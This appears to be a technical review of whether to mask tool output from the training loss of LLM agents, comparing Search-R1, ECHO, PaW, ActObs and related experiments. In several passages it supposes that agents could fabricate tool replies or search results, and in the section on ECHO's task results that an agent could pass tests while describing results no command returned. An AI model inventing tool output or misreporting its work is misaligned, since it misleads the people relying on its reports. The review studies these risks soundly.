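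Bansal and colleagues blame their faulty mask on Qwen3's template, which they say removes the turn-end token from every assistant turn except the last. Hugging Face's test casts doubt on this. If the template removed that token when a tool result follows, the one-line change to the reasoning block would not have been enough to pass the test. Another part of Bansal and colleagues' software may have removed the token, such as a server that processed the model's output.

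The harm depends on the starting model. A chat model that already stops reliably may keep doing so after a short fine-tuning run with the token masked. A base model has never learned to stop after a tool call, and training with the token masked won't teach it to. As the earlier calculation showed, even a 1% chance per call of running on matters over 30 calls.

Of the faults that engineers describe, the risk of fabricated tool replies is greatest when the turn-end token is missing from the text altogether and tool output counts in the loss. The model is then trained to follow its call with the header of the tool's turn and the tool's output, as in the plain-text format. None of the reports shows a model that learned to fabricate replies this way.

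Even when the loss mask is correct, a model can continue into the tool's turn because the program running it doesn't stop at the right token. Some base models come with an end-of-sequence token that differs from the turn-end token in their chat template. The model may then write the turn-end token correctly while the program stops only at the end-of-sequence token. Hugging Face tells developers to align the two so that responses end correctly.

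### Checks on the mask

Verma recommends building the mask together with the transcript and stopping the run if the two differ in length, if any value is not zero or one, or if there are no ones at all. Bansal and colleagues check before every GRPO update that the tokens with a one decode to valid assistant text. These checks take seconds, but each finds only some of the faults:

| Fault | Lengths match | Mask contains ones | Ones decode to assistant text | All turn-end tokens have a one |
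|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values are zero | missed | found | missed | found |
| Tool output counts | missed | missed | found | missed |
| Turn-end tokens masked | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Mask shifted as in the example | found | missed | found | found |

Neither list of checks includes the last column, although it is the only column that reveals a masked turn-end token. For the lamp transcript, the software would only have to confirm that two turn-end tokens have a mask value of one. Verma also suggests decoding one transcript with its mask overlaid and reading it. This takes about thirty seconds and could reveal any of these faults to someone who knows to look at the turn ends.

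Checking the mask shows only what the model will train on, so a developer has to let the model generate freely to see what it has learned. Verma's plan for the web agent requires the model to produce parseable tool calls in free generation before supervised fine-tuning counts as finished. This test would catch a model that learned nothing because its mask was empty, unless the model could already make such calls. It could still pass a model that writes a valid call and then invents the reply, because the parser may read only the call, or the program may stop generation there. To find invented replies, a developer has to let the model continue after the call and read what it writes.

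## Reinforcement learning experiments with and without loss on tool output

In 2025, two groups trained search agents by reinforcement learning with and without a mask on the retrieved text. In both cases, the agents trained with the mask answered more questions correctly. In 2026, several groups deliberately trained agents on tool output during reinforcement learning, and most reported that this improved the agents. These results are compatible because the 2025 and 2026 experiments applied different losses to the tool output.

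### Search agents trained without the mask

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model writes each query between a pair of tags. After the closing tag, the program pauses generation to insert the three best-matching passages. A run earns a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

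The comparison used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method closely related to GRPO. Instead of comparing runs on the same question, PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from the text so far. With the settings Jin and colleagues chose, the advantage $A_t$ of a token is the final reward minus this prediction. Training then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 0.8, 1.2)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

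where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that produced the run. The clipped term limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. With the mask, the average covers only the tokens that the model wrote. Without it, the same expression also covers the retrieved passages, so PPO has the same problem as unmasked GRPO: whether real tool output becomes more or less probable depends on how the run ended.

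Removing the mask lowered the average score over seven sets of questions from 43.1% to 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 26.2% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Jin and colleagues call the masked version consistently better. It scored higher on all seven sets at 7B but on only five at 3B, though the two exceptions are tiny. On Bamboogle, one of the exceptions, the unmasked 3B model answered 13 of 125 questions correctly and the masked one answered 11.

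The paper reports one score per setting, and scores in this setup also vary a lot for other reasons. The same 7B model trained with GRPO instead of PPO, with the mask in place, scored 35.0%, hardly better than PPO without the mask. The harm from unmasking is credible because it appears at both model sizes, but 8.8 points is a rough estimate.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, made the same comparison with Llama-3.2-3B and found a smaller effect. The average was 36.07% with the mask and 34.53% without it. The masked model was ahead on five of the seven sets and tied on the other two. Like Jin and colleagues, they explain that applying "the same optimization procedure" to text the model doesn't control can make training unstable. Without the mask, those tokens therefore received the policy gradient here too.

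The effect may be smaller because of the algorithm. Sun and colleagues mostly used REINFORCE, an older method that weights each token's log-probability by the reward of the run. Their reward measures word overlap with the correct answer and is never negative, so it never makes real search results less probable unless the software subtracts an average first. The documents may also have been easier to predict because a language model wrote them.

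Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid paying for web searches during training, so they fine-tuned a second model to act as the search engine. Given the agent's query, the original question and the correct answer, this model wrote five short documents. A 3B agent trained with a 14B simulator scored 34.5% with real Google results, compared with 32.8% for an agent trained on Google from the start. Light fine-tuning was therefore enough to teach a model to write usable, though not always accurate, tool output. One simulated document puts Geraint Thomas third in the 2018 Tour de France, which he won. However, the simulator was instructed to write search results, so its success doesn't show that a search agent would write them when it should be waiting for real results.

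### ECHO's separate prediction loss

Shrivastava and colleagues developed ECHO for command-line agents, which produce a lot of informative output even when they fail. In their runs with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts solved the task, so GRPO had little to learn from. ECHO therefore adds its separate next-token loss on terminal output, with a weight $\lambda$. For each run, this loss is

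$$L_{\text{Env}}(O) = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O'} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

where $O'$ is the part of the observations $O$ that the loss covers. Shrivastava and colleagues leave out the warnings that their program adds after a badly formatted command. The model memorized these within about 60 training steps, when the loss on them had fallen from about 5.6 to under 0.05. The loss on real terminal output levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10, because file names and byte counts remain partly unpredictable.

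Of the seven weights tested for the tool-output loss, ranging from 0.001 to 0.2, those from 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. With smaller weights, the loss was too weak to improve prediction reliably. At 0.1, the agent's performance stalled or fell. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, and the agent issued commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The main text gives a weight of 0.05 for all reported experiments, but the appendix also lists 0.02, apparently for the model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

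The collapse is surprising because the observation loss only trains the model to predict the output of a given command, and doesn't directly reward it for choosing predictable commands. The effect must come indirectly, through the parameters the model uses both to predict output and to choose commands. A strong observation loss could disrupt the choice of commands faster than a sparse reward can repair it.

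Shrivastava and colleagues tested ECHO on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. The counts below are based on those 445 attempts. OpenThinker-Agent is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert runs.

| Starting model | Solved after GRPO | Solved after ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70% (12 attempts) | 5.17% (23 attempts) |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17% (23 attempts) | 10.79% (48 attempts) |
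| OpenThinker-Agent | 7.64% (34 attempts) | 7.87% (35 attempts) |

Each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The 14B gain is more than 2.5 times that standard error, but the 8B gain is only 1.2 times as large and could be due to chance. The 8B gain is more convincing alongside the results on val100, a set of 100 tasks held out from the training collection, where the share of solved attempts rose from 54.9% with GRPO to 63.7% with ECHO.

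ECHO also made the models much better at predicting terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this by teacher-forced prediction on 2,168 runs by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. For Qwen3-8B, the average loss per token of terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on val100, so the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from 0.75 to 0.93. The loss fell less on two less familiar sets of tasks, from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. GRPO alone barely changed these losses, although it made the agents better at the tasks. Because Qwen3-32B had chosen the commands, the ECHO models could not have done well merely by predicting the results of commands they tend to choose themselves.

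Other groups have had mixed results with ECHO. Zhang and colleagues used it at a weight of 0.05 on models they had first fine-tuned with masked observations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, their 4B model solved 5.9% of attempts after ECHO and 5.6% after GRPO. Their 8B model solved 9.6% after ECHO and 12.3% after GRPO, a gap well outside the margin of error. The 8B model solved slightly more tasks at least once in 16 attempts after ECHO, 25.8% against 23.6%, but that gain is within the margin. Like the result for OpenThinker-Agent, this suggests that ECHO helps less on this benchmark when a model has already learned from expert runs.

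Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, tested ECHO at a weight of 0.02 on search questions and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They report 18 comparisons across models and reinforcement learning algorithms, in which ECHO did better than the same algorithm alone in 11 and worse in seven. All seven losses came from models with 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters, while models with at least 3 billion improved every time, usually by one to three points. This fits Shrivastava and colleagues' suggestion that the two objectives compete for limited capacity in small models, but it doesn't explain the drop in Zhang and colleagues' 8B model.

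### PaW and the choice of what to predict

Real observations contain many details that an agent doesn't need, such as product codes and random identifiers. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaW, a method designed to reduce the influence of such details. PaW differs from ECHO in which observations it uses, how it scores each token and how much weight it gives the result.

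PaW first selects transitions, each consisting of the history, an action and the observation that followed. It estimates how uncertain the model was about an action from the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens:

$$H(a) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i} \log q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of the action's $i$-th token. PaW keeps the 75% of transitions with the highest values and drops the rest from the observation loss. If the model gave every token of lookup_price(4417) a probability of 0.99, the value would be only 0.01, and PaW would probably drop the price that came back. Lu and colleagues argue that the outcomes of uncertain decisions teach a model more than the outcomes of routine ones.

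For the remaining observations, PaW replaces the usual loss of $-\log p$ with a gentler one:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_i m_i\,(1 - p_i), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tokens that already have a probability above 0.2 drop out, since the model predicts them well enough. Very improbable tokens stay in but have little effect. The strength with which a loss pushes up a token's score inside the model is $1-p$ for the usual loss and $p(1-p)$ for PaW's. For the observation in the lamp transcript, with the probabilities used earlier, the two losses compare as follows:

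| Token | Probability | Push from the usual loss | Push from PaW's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| : | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 38.50 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| euros | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The usual loss has its largest gradient on the price, which the model can learn only by memorization. PaW's loss almost ignores this observation. Its gradient is largest for tokens with probabilities just under 0.2, where it reaches a maximum of 0.16. Lu and colleagues checked which tokens lose influence in WebShop. Of the 1,000 least probable tokens in their sample, 81% were surface details, mostly product identifiers, and 0.2% mattered for the task.

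The weight on PaW's loss depends on how well the agent is doing. For each group of runs on the same task, it is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\bar{R}}{R_{\max}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward. If four of 16 runs find the lamp's price, the weight is 0.75. It rises to 1 when every run fails and falls to 0 when every run succeeds.

Lu and colleagues tested PaW on WebShop, on search questions and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. These are averages over three training runs:

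| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with PaW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, household chores | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shopping | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, household chores | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shopping | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search questions | 43.9% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search questions | 47.9% | 48.8% |

The gains for the 1.5B model are fairly clear. Those for the 7B model are about the size of the variation between training runs, although PaW was ahead in all six comparisons. The largest gain was with Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, where the success rate rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. With GRPO alone, this model almost never earned a reward, so it had almost no training signal. The observation loss provided one until the model began to succeed.

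PaW also improved prediction. Lu and colleagues tested each model on 256 unseen household cases, asking it to pick the real observation that followed an action from eight options. The original model chose correctly 28% of the time, the GRPO model 22% and the PaW model 42%. GRPO made the model slightly worse at prediction in this test, while Shrivastava and colleagues found almost no change on terminal output.

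Lu and colleagues paired actions with the wrong observations to test whether the content of the observations mattered. Success on household chores fell from 77.9% to 72.2%, close to the 70.0% of plain GRPO, which supports their view that the model learns from the link between an action and its result. Replacing the observations with random tokens gave 69.8%, but this is a weaker test because random tokens have probabilities near zero, and PaW's loss barely responds to such tokens.

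When Lu and colleagues replaced their own loss with the usual next-token loss, the 1.5B model did worse than with plain GRPO, scoring 68.5% on household chores and 57.2% on shopping. They take this as evidence that the usual loss overfits noise. However, they seem to have kept their adaptive weight, which starts near 1 and was probably still around 0.3 at the end of the household runs. Shrivastava and colleagues saw runs collapse at a weight of 0.2, so the result may show only that the weight was too high for the usual loss.

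Ran and colleagues filter observations by a different rule. They split each observation into sentences or page elements, show the model one piece at a time in place of the whole, and measure how probable each piece makes the model's actual next response. Only pieces that score well above the average for that observation count toward the loss, and the loss on each observation shrinks as the model gets better at predicting it. This method beat plain reinforcement learning and ECHO in all their comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B on questions that require several searches, it scored 22.1%, against 18.9% for GRPO and 17.7% for ECHO. About half of the gain over GRPO remained when they turned off the selection and kept only the shrinking loss.

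PaW would give the lamp's price almost no weight because it is hard to predict, while Ran and colleagues' method would favour it because the answer depends on it. Favouring such details could improve the agent's grasp of what matters, but it also concentrates training on facts that the agent is supposed to look up. If memorized facts lead to fabrication, Ran and colleagues' method would seem riskier, though neither group tested this.

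Other groups have developed similar methods. *TAPO* (2026) adds a loss for predicting the next observation. *EnvRL* (2026) combines such a loss with a second task, in which the model sees a change in the environment and must infer the action that caused it. The weight on both extra losses decreases during training.

### Prime Intellect's experiments

*True Agents Model the World* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how an observation loss can go wrong. In it, the AI company Prime Intellect reports on its own early experiments, which trained agents in two environments. In one, the agent writes programs in Forth, a little-used programming language, and has tools to submit code, run it and look up documentation. In the other, it answers questions by searching the web.

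The largest model in Prime Intellect's experiments was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The observation loss covered only the output of the two code tools. At a weight of 0.05, which Shrivastava and colleagues had used successfully, performance on held-out Forth problems began to collapse after about 50 steps, though the other tests were unaffected. At a weight of 0.005, the agent submitted code with fewer errors and did better on held-out problems than with plain reinforcement learning for most of the run. After about 500 steps, its held-out scores suddenly dropped. By then it had gone through the 419 training problems almost ten times, so it may have overfitted, but Prime Intellect doesn't rule out a random crash.

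A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, trained for 500 steps at much higher observation-loss weights, 0.05 and 1.0, without collapsing. It also solved more of the harder Forth problems than with plain reinforcement learning. The company also used different optimizers, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The GLM runs used signSGD, which uses the sign of each parameter's gradient and ignores its size. Where the reward provides almost no gradient, even a tiny observation loss therefore determines which way a parameter moves. A weight that is safe with one optimizer may be too high for another.

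The results also depended on the type of tool. In a 1,000-step run with a loss weight of 0.5, Qwen3-4B collapsed after about 600 steps when the loss covered all three tools. When the loss covered only the code tools, the model showed no overfitting after more than 38 passes through the data. A program's output follows from its code, so a model can learn general rules for predicting it, whereas documentation is harder to predict without memorizing it.

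Predicting web search results also depends largely on memorization. With the loss on tool output weighted at 0.05, the search agent at first did better on held-out questions than one trained with plain reinforcement learning. Shortly before step 600, its training reward rose faster while its held-out scores crashed. Prime Intellect reports that this happened at about one pass through the training questions. But the company also reports 2,230 questions and 16 per step, so one pass takes about 140 steps and the crash would have come in the fifth. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, the safe period is longer than the report suggests, though still shorter than for Forth code.

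Agents that memorize what their tools return might stop using the tools, and this may have happened in Prime Intellect's experiments with documentation lookups. In several runs, the observation loss at first made agents look things up more often. In the 1,000-step runs, lookups by agents trained with the loss peaked shortly after step 50 and then fell to very few, while agents trained without it kept consulting the documentation far more. Prime Intellect suspects that the models had learned the documentation and no longer needed it. This may be harmless for a stable programming language, but an agent that relied on memory for current prices would often be wrong. The web-search agents, by contrast, searched more as training went on.

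Prime Intellect also tried training on the observation loss alone, without the reward. This clearly made the agents worse at their tasks, and the company advises against it. Shrivastava and colleagues had more success training their best 8B model this way for another 100 steps. It improved on three sets of tasks, by 3.8, 5.2 and 10.0 points, and got worse on a fourth by 3.9. For all but the set that resembled the model's earlier training, they kept only runs in which every tool call was valid, because the model otherwise learned to predict the error messages it caused. They also report scores from the best point in training, which makes the results look better. The two findings are compatible, because Shrivastava and colleagues started from an agent that could already do many of the tasks, while Prime Intellect ran short early tests with a 4B model.

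### Why unmasking and a prediction loss have different effects

Prime Intellect's description of its software shows how these experiments are related. Reinforcement learning multiplies the log-probability of each token by a coefficient, the advantage. For tokens in a tool's output, masking sets this coefficient to zero, while an observation loss sets it to a small positive constant. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the coefficient for these tokens became the run's advantage, which may be large and is often negative.

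The difference is considerable even in a simple case. In the earlier group of 16 runs, the advantages were 1.73 for success and −0.58 for failure. If each run contains 1,000 tokens written by the model and 1,000 observation tokens, unmasked GRPO averages over all 2,000 tokens, while ECHO averages over the observation tokens separately and multiplies by 0.05. The table shows the resulting coefficient on one observation token, in units of 0.00001.

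| Outcome | Unmasked GRPO | ECHO with a weight of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The run succeeds | 87 | 5 |
| The run fails | −29 | 5 |
| All 16 runs fail | 0 | 5 |

In a successful run, unmasked GRPO pushes the model towards the real tool output about 17 times as hard as ECHO does. In a failed run, it pushes the model away from that output nearly six times as hard as ECHO pushes towards it. PPO calculates advantages differently, but it also gives tool output a negative coefficient whenever a run does worse than predicted.

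Negative coefficients also make training less stable. An ordinary prediction loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. With a negative coefficient, the loss keeps falling without limit as the probability of the real text approaches zero. Clipping limits the change in each update, but the probability can still fall further over many updates. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on stopping unpromising runs early, reports large gradient spikes when the loss covers observations and the environment returns unexpected text.

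The probability ratio $\rho_t$ in the PPO formula could contribute to such spikes. The ratio works well for tokens that the model sampled, since these rarely have extremely low probabilities. But tool output can contain extremely improbable tokens. Lu and colleagues found that their model gave some parts of product codes probabilities of around one in a trillion. A token with a probability of 0.8 can become at most 1.25 times as probable, but a token with a probability of one in a trillion can become ten times as probable and still have a negligible probability. When the advantage is negative, the PPO formula doesn't clip such an increase, so the token's gradient also grows tenfold. Neither Prime Intellect's observation loss nor ECHO's prediction term includes the ratio.

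The best evidence for this explanation comes from Ran and colleagues, whose search experiments closely resemble those of Jin and colleagues. Both groups trained on the same two sets of questions, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and retrieved three passages at a time. Jin and colleagues found that removing the mask for Qwen2.5-7B lowered the average score by 8.8 points. When Ran and colleagues added ECHO's loss to a model of the same family and size, scores rose by 0.8 points on simple questions and 2.5 on questions that need several searches. The comparison isn't exact, because Ran and colleagues used GRPO and updated only a small set of added parameters. But their result makes it unlikely that search results are simply bad training targets.

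It is less clear how much of the harm in Search-R1 came from the coefficients being negative and how much from their size. Large positive weights are also harmful, as ECHO's collapse at a weight of 0.2 shows. Removing the mask only in successful runs, or giving observations a constant positive weight as large as a typical advantage, could separate the two effects, but none of these studies tried either.

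### Measurements of prediction and fabrication

None of these studies counted fabricated observations.

| Study | Task performance | Prediction of real tool output | Fabricated observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | exact answers | not measured | not counted |
| Sun and colleagues | exact answers | not measured | not counted |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | tasks that pass tests | loss on another model's runs | not counted |
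| Lu and colleagues | completed tasks, exact answers | perplexity, multiple choice | not counted |
| Prime Intellect | reward, held-out tasks | loss on code tools | not counted |
| Ran and colleagues | exact answers, purchases | not measured | not counted |

The results for unmasked search agents don't support Verma's warning that such agents invent tool output. Jin and colleagues' agents gave fewer correct answers, but they could have searched badly, misread the passages or answered from memory. Their program also stops the model as soon as it finishes a query, which would have kept most invented search results from appearing. A model could still write a block of invented results without making a query, and the run would earn the full reward if the final answer happened to be correct.

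In use, PaW's household agent writes an action, and the program puts the resulting observation into a new prompt. During training, PaW instead appends the observation directly to the text that ends with the action. If no turn-end token separates the two, the loss trains the model to write the observation after its action, as in the plain-text format. The weak loss on very improbable tokens limits this effect at first, but the effect would grow if the opening words of an observation became more likely. Lu and colleagues don't describe the separator or report how often their agents write past the end of an action.

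ECHO's task results are indirect evidence against frequent fabrication. Terminal tasks end with tests of the files and programs the agent leaves behind. An agent that often invented command output would act on false information and fail more of these tests, but ECHO agents usually passed more of them than GRPO agents did. The tests don't check what an agent reports about its work, so an agent could pass them and still describe a result that no command returned.

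## Supervised fine-tuning experiments with and without loss on tool output

Supervised fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison of masks than reinforcement learning. It doesn't weight the loss by advantages, so including real tool output in the loss always makes that output more probable, and two training runs can differ only in the mask. Few researchers have made this comparison. Masking tool output remains the standard advice in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and the practice in *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for producing tool-use data.

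*Impact of prompt masking on LLM agent planning performance*, published in June 2024 by a developer who goes by krasserm, describes an early test on a planner, a model that describes the next step of a task and picks a tool for it. The planner's prompt contains the earlier steps and summaries of what the tools returned. The unmasked version was trained on the whole text, and the masked version only on the planner's own output. Over 12 evaluation runs in a simulated environment, the unmasked planner had a pass rate of 88% and the masked one 85%, with a p-value of 0.10. The unmasked version was also trained on the rest of the prompt, so even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of training on the tool summaries. Like the comparison in FireAct, the test suggests that masking has little effect on task scores straight after fine-tuning.

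### The ActObs experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test on their 50,000 command-line transcripts, generated by the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one pass through the data, once with the observations masked and once with the observation loss at full weight ($\lambda = 1$), a method they call ActObs. They then gave every model the same GRPO training, with 135 steps on 2,392 other command-line tasks and no loss on observations.

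The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each of the 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task with $n$ attempts and $c$ successes, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A task with two successes in 16 attempts scores 12.5% at pass@1, 45% at pass@4 and 100% at pass@16. Pass@1 measures how reliable the agent is, while pass@16 is the share of tasks it solved at least once.

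| Model | Pass@1, masked | Pass@1, unmasked | Pass@16, masked | Pass@16, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after fine-tuning | 4.5% | 4.4% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| 4B after GRPO | 5.6% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B after fine-tuning | 9.2% | 7.9% | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| 8B after GRPO | 12.3% | 11.0% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

After fine-tuning, the two 4B models performed equally well. The masked 8B model was 1.3 points ahead at pass@1, but this lead was less than twice its standard error. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the time limit, the unmasked 8B model did better, and succeeded in 10.1% of attempts compared with 7.9% for the masked one.

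GRPO raised pass@1 by 2.7 points for the unmasked 4B model and 1.1 points for the masked one, which left the unmasked model ahead by nearly three standard errors. At 8B, both models gained 3.1 points, so the masked model kept its lead at pass@1. But the unmasked model solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once and the masked model solved 21, a difference of just under two standard errors. These standard errors cover only the variation between attempts, not between training runs.

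The clearest gain came on 225 code-editing problems unlike anything in the training data, where the unmasked 4B model succeeded on 13.9% of attempts after GRPO and the masked one on 9.7%. Before GRPO, both had been worse at code editing than the original Qwen3-4B. At 8B the gap was smaller, 14.2% against 12.7%, and could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues used ECHO instead of plain GRPO, the unmasked models were ahead or level in most comparisons, so one kind of observation loss doesn't simply replace the other.

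Zhang and colleagues attribute the 8B result to how the models explore. The masked model succeeded more often, 175 times against 156, but on fewer tasks. The unmasked model spread its probability more evenly over possible commands, mainly in the later parts, such as file paths and settings. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needs more than the default 128 megabytes of memory. The unmasked model tried one setting after another until it reached 1,024 megabytes, and no other model they tested solved the task. Sampling the masked model at a higher temperature, to make its choices as varied as the unmasked model's, did not close the gap.

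As the weight $\lambda$ rose from 0 through 0.05 and 0.25 to 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4% and then to 11.0% at both higher weights. The differences between neighbouring weights are too small to rely on individually, but the overall pattern suggests a trade-off, so an agent that gets only one attempt might do better with a low weight or none.

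### How masked training affects prediction

The most direct evidence on whether agents learn to predict tool output comes from the models before GRPO. Zhang and colleagues used teacher-forced prediction on 300 held-out transcripts to compare the fine-tuned models with the original Qwen3. Masked fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting terminal output in most positions. Unmasked fine-tuning made it better, including on error messages and shell prompts.

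Part of this improvement comes from learning a fixed phrase, which requires little understanding of tools. Every observation in the training data begins with "New Terminal Output:", and a model can learn that from a few examples. Suppose the lamp transcript's observation began with a four-token phrase with a loss of 2 per token. Added to the total loss of 8.22 on the original four tokens, this would make the average over all eight 2.03. Learning the phrase perfectly would lower the average to 1.03, even if the model learned nothing about lamps or prices. Zhang and colleagues therefore plotted the improvement by position. It was largest on the opening phrase, but the unmasked model also did better on the text that followed.

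The loss of predictive ability seems specific to fine-tuning on masked transcripts. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GRPO alone barely changed how well their models predicted terminal output. This may be because fine-tuning changes a model more. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a peak learning rate ten times higher in fine-tuning than in GRPO.

A model trained without loss on tool output predicts that output less well, but this doesn't make it more likely to stop and wait for the terminal instead of inventing a reply. If it did invent one, the reply would probably be further from the real output.

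### The gradient measurements

To see how masked training affects prediction, Zhang and colleagues measured gradients at checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. On the same 256 held-out transcripts, they computed one gradient for the model's own tokens, $g_{\text{act}}$, and one for the observations, $g_{\text{obs}}$. They did this for both models, although the masked model never trained on the second gradient. They then compared the directions and lengths of the two:

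$$c = \frac{g_{\text{obs}} \cdot g_{\text{act}}}{\|g_{\text{obs}}\|\,\|g_{\text{act}}\|}, \qquad r = \frac{\|g_{\text{obs}}\|}{\|g_{\text{act}}\|}$$

The cosine $c$ is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It started at 0.83, so at first the same changes helped the model with both kinds of text, probably because it was learning the general format of the transcripts. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, $c$ fell to noise level and stayed there. The ratio $r$ then rose to about 41 in masked training, but stayed near 0.5 when the loss also covered observations. The masked model had learned almost all it could about its own tokens, so $g_{\text{act}}$ was small, but its observation loss could still fall steeply.

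The effect of these values on prediction follows from a short calculation. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the model's own tokens changes the two losses by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{act}} \approx -\eta\,\|g_{\text{act}}\|^2, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{obs}} \approx -\eta\, r\, c\,\|g_{\text{act}}\|^2$$

While $c$ is 0.83, masked training also makes the model better at predicting tool output. Once $c$ reaches 0, the gradients are perpendicular, and a small training step makes the model neither better nor worse at it. This explains why masked training stops helping, but not why the model ends up worse than the original.

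The high ratio may explain the rest. If $r$ is 41 and $c$ is −0.01, a value easily mistaken for noise, the observation loss rises by 0.41 for each unit of decrease in the loss on the model's own tokens. Over hundreds of steps, this could produce the decline that Zhang and colleagues observed. They do not make this calculation, and it leaves out the effects of larger steps and of the optimizer. But it suggests that even a weak conflict between the two losses can matter when nothing in training corrects it.

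### Training on the wrong observations

Zhang and colleagues also trained several 8B models on altered data. These are their scores after fine-tuning, before any GRPO:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations masked | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Loss on the real observations | 7.9% | 16.1% |
| Unrelated server logs in place of observations | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| Observations taken from other transcripts | 3.7% | 9.0% |
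| Loss on observations only | 0% | 0% |
| Masked training, then loss on observations only | 0% | 0% |

Among the models that still trained on their own tokens, the one given observations from other transcripts performed worst. It repeated the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for the model given the real observations. It may have learned to ignore terminal output because the output in its training data was unrelated to the command. The swapped text probably also served as context for the next command, so the harm could have come from that context rather than from the loss.

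The model scored as well with the unrelated logs as with real observations, even though these logs too had nothing to do with the commands. This result is harder to explain, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the logs were so clearly different that they did not mislead the model. They report no scores after GRPO for either altered version, so it is unclear whether the later gains depend on real observations. In Lu and colleagues' test of PaW, mismatched observations removed most of the gain.

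Models trained only on observations, either throughout or in their last stage, solved nothing. Masked training alone produces an agent that solves 9.2% of attempts, but in the last row, a further stage on observations reduced that to zero. Such a model might write terminal output where it should write a command, which is close to what Verma warns about, or it might write commands in a broken format. Zhang and colleagues give only the scores, so either explanation is possible. At least on these tasks, the collapse did not occur when the loss covered the model's own tokens and the observations together.

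The timing of the observation loss also mattered. One 8B model trained on observations for a full pass and then on its own tokens for another. After GRPO, it solved 21 tasks, no more than the masked model. Another had the observation loss for only the first 100 steps and reached 19.1% at pass@8 after GRPO, below the masked model's 21.0%. Models seem to gradually lose what they learned about predicting tool output, or at least to stop benefiting from it, once they train only on their own tokens.

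### Separate training on predicted outcomes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success with a separate prediction stage in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. They let an untrained agent try its own alternatives at each step of an expert's run and recorded the results. They trained the model to predict these results and those of the expert's actions, then fine-tuned it on the expert's actions alone. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 24 combinations of eight benchmarks and three models. The gains ranged from 0.9 points on search questions to 18.4 on WebShop, and models trained this way stayed ahead after GRPO.

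The separate stage may have worked here because of where the observations came from. Expert transcripts mostly show what follows from good actions, as in the example of the expert who always opens the right box. The alternative actions in *Early Experience* include mistakes and their consequences, such as the error message after an invalid date. However, the method adds both new data and a new training target, and the extra data can be up to ten times larger than the expert set, so the results don't isolate the effect of masking the loss on tool output.

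Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, come closest to measuring hallucination. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to write function calls, with and without extra examples in which it predicted the outcome of a call. On requests that none of the available tools could serve, the model correctly refrained from calling a tool 58.1% of the time without these examples and 76.3% with them. Accuracy on ordinary calls also rose, from 70.3% to 72.9%, so the model had not simply become reluctant to use tools.

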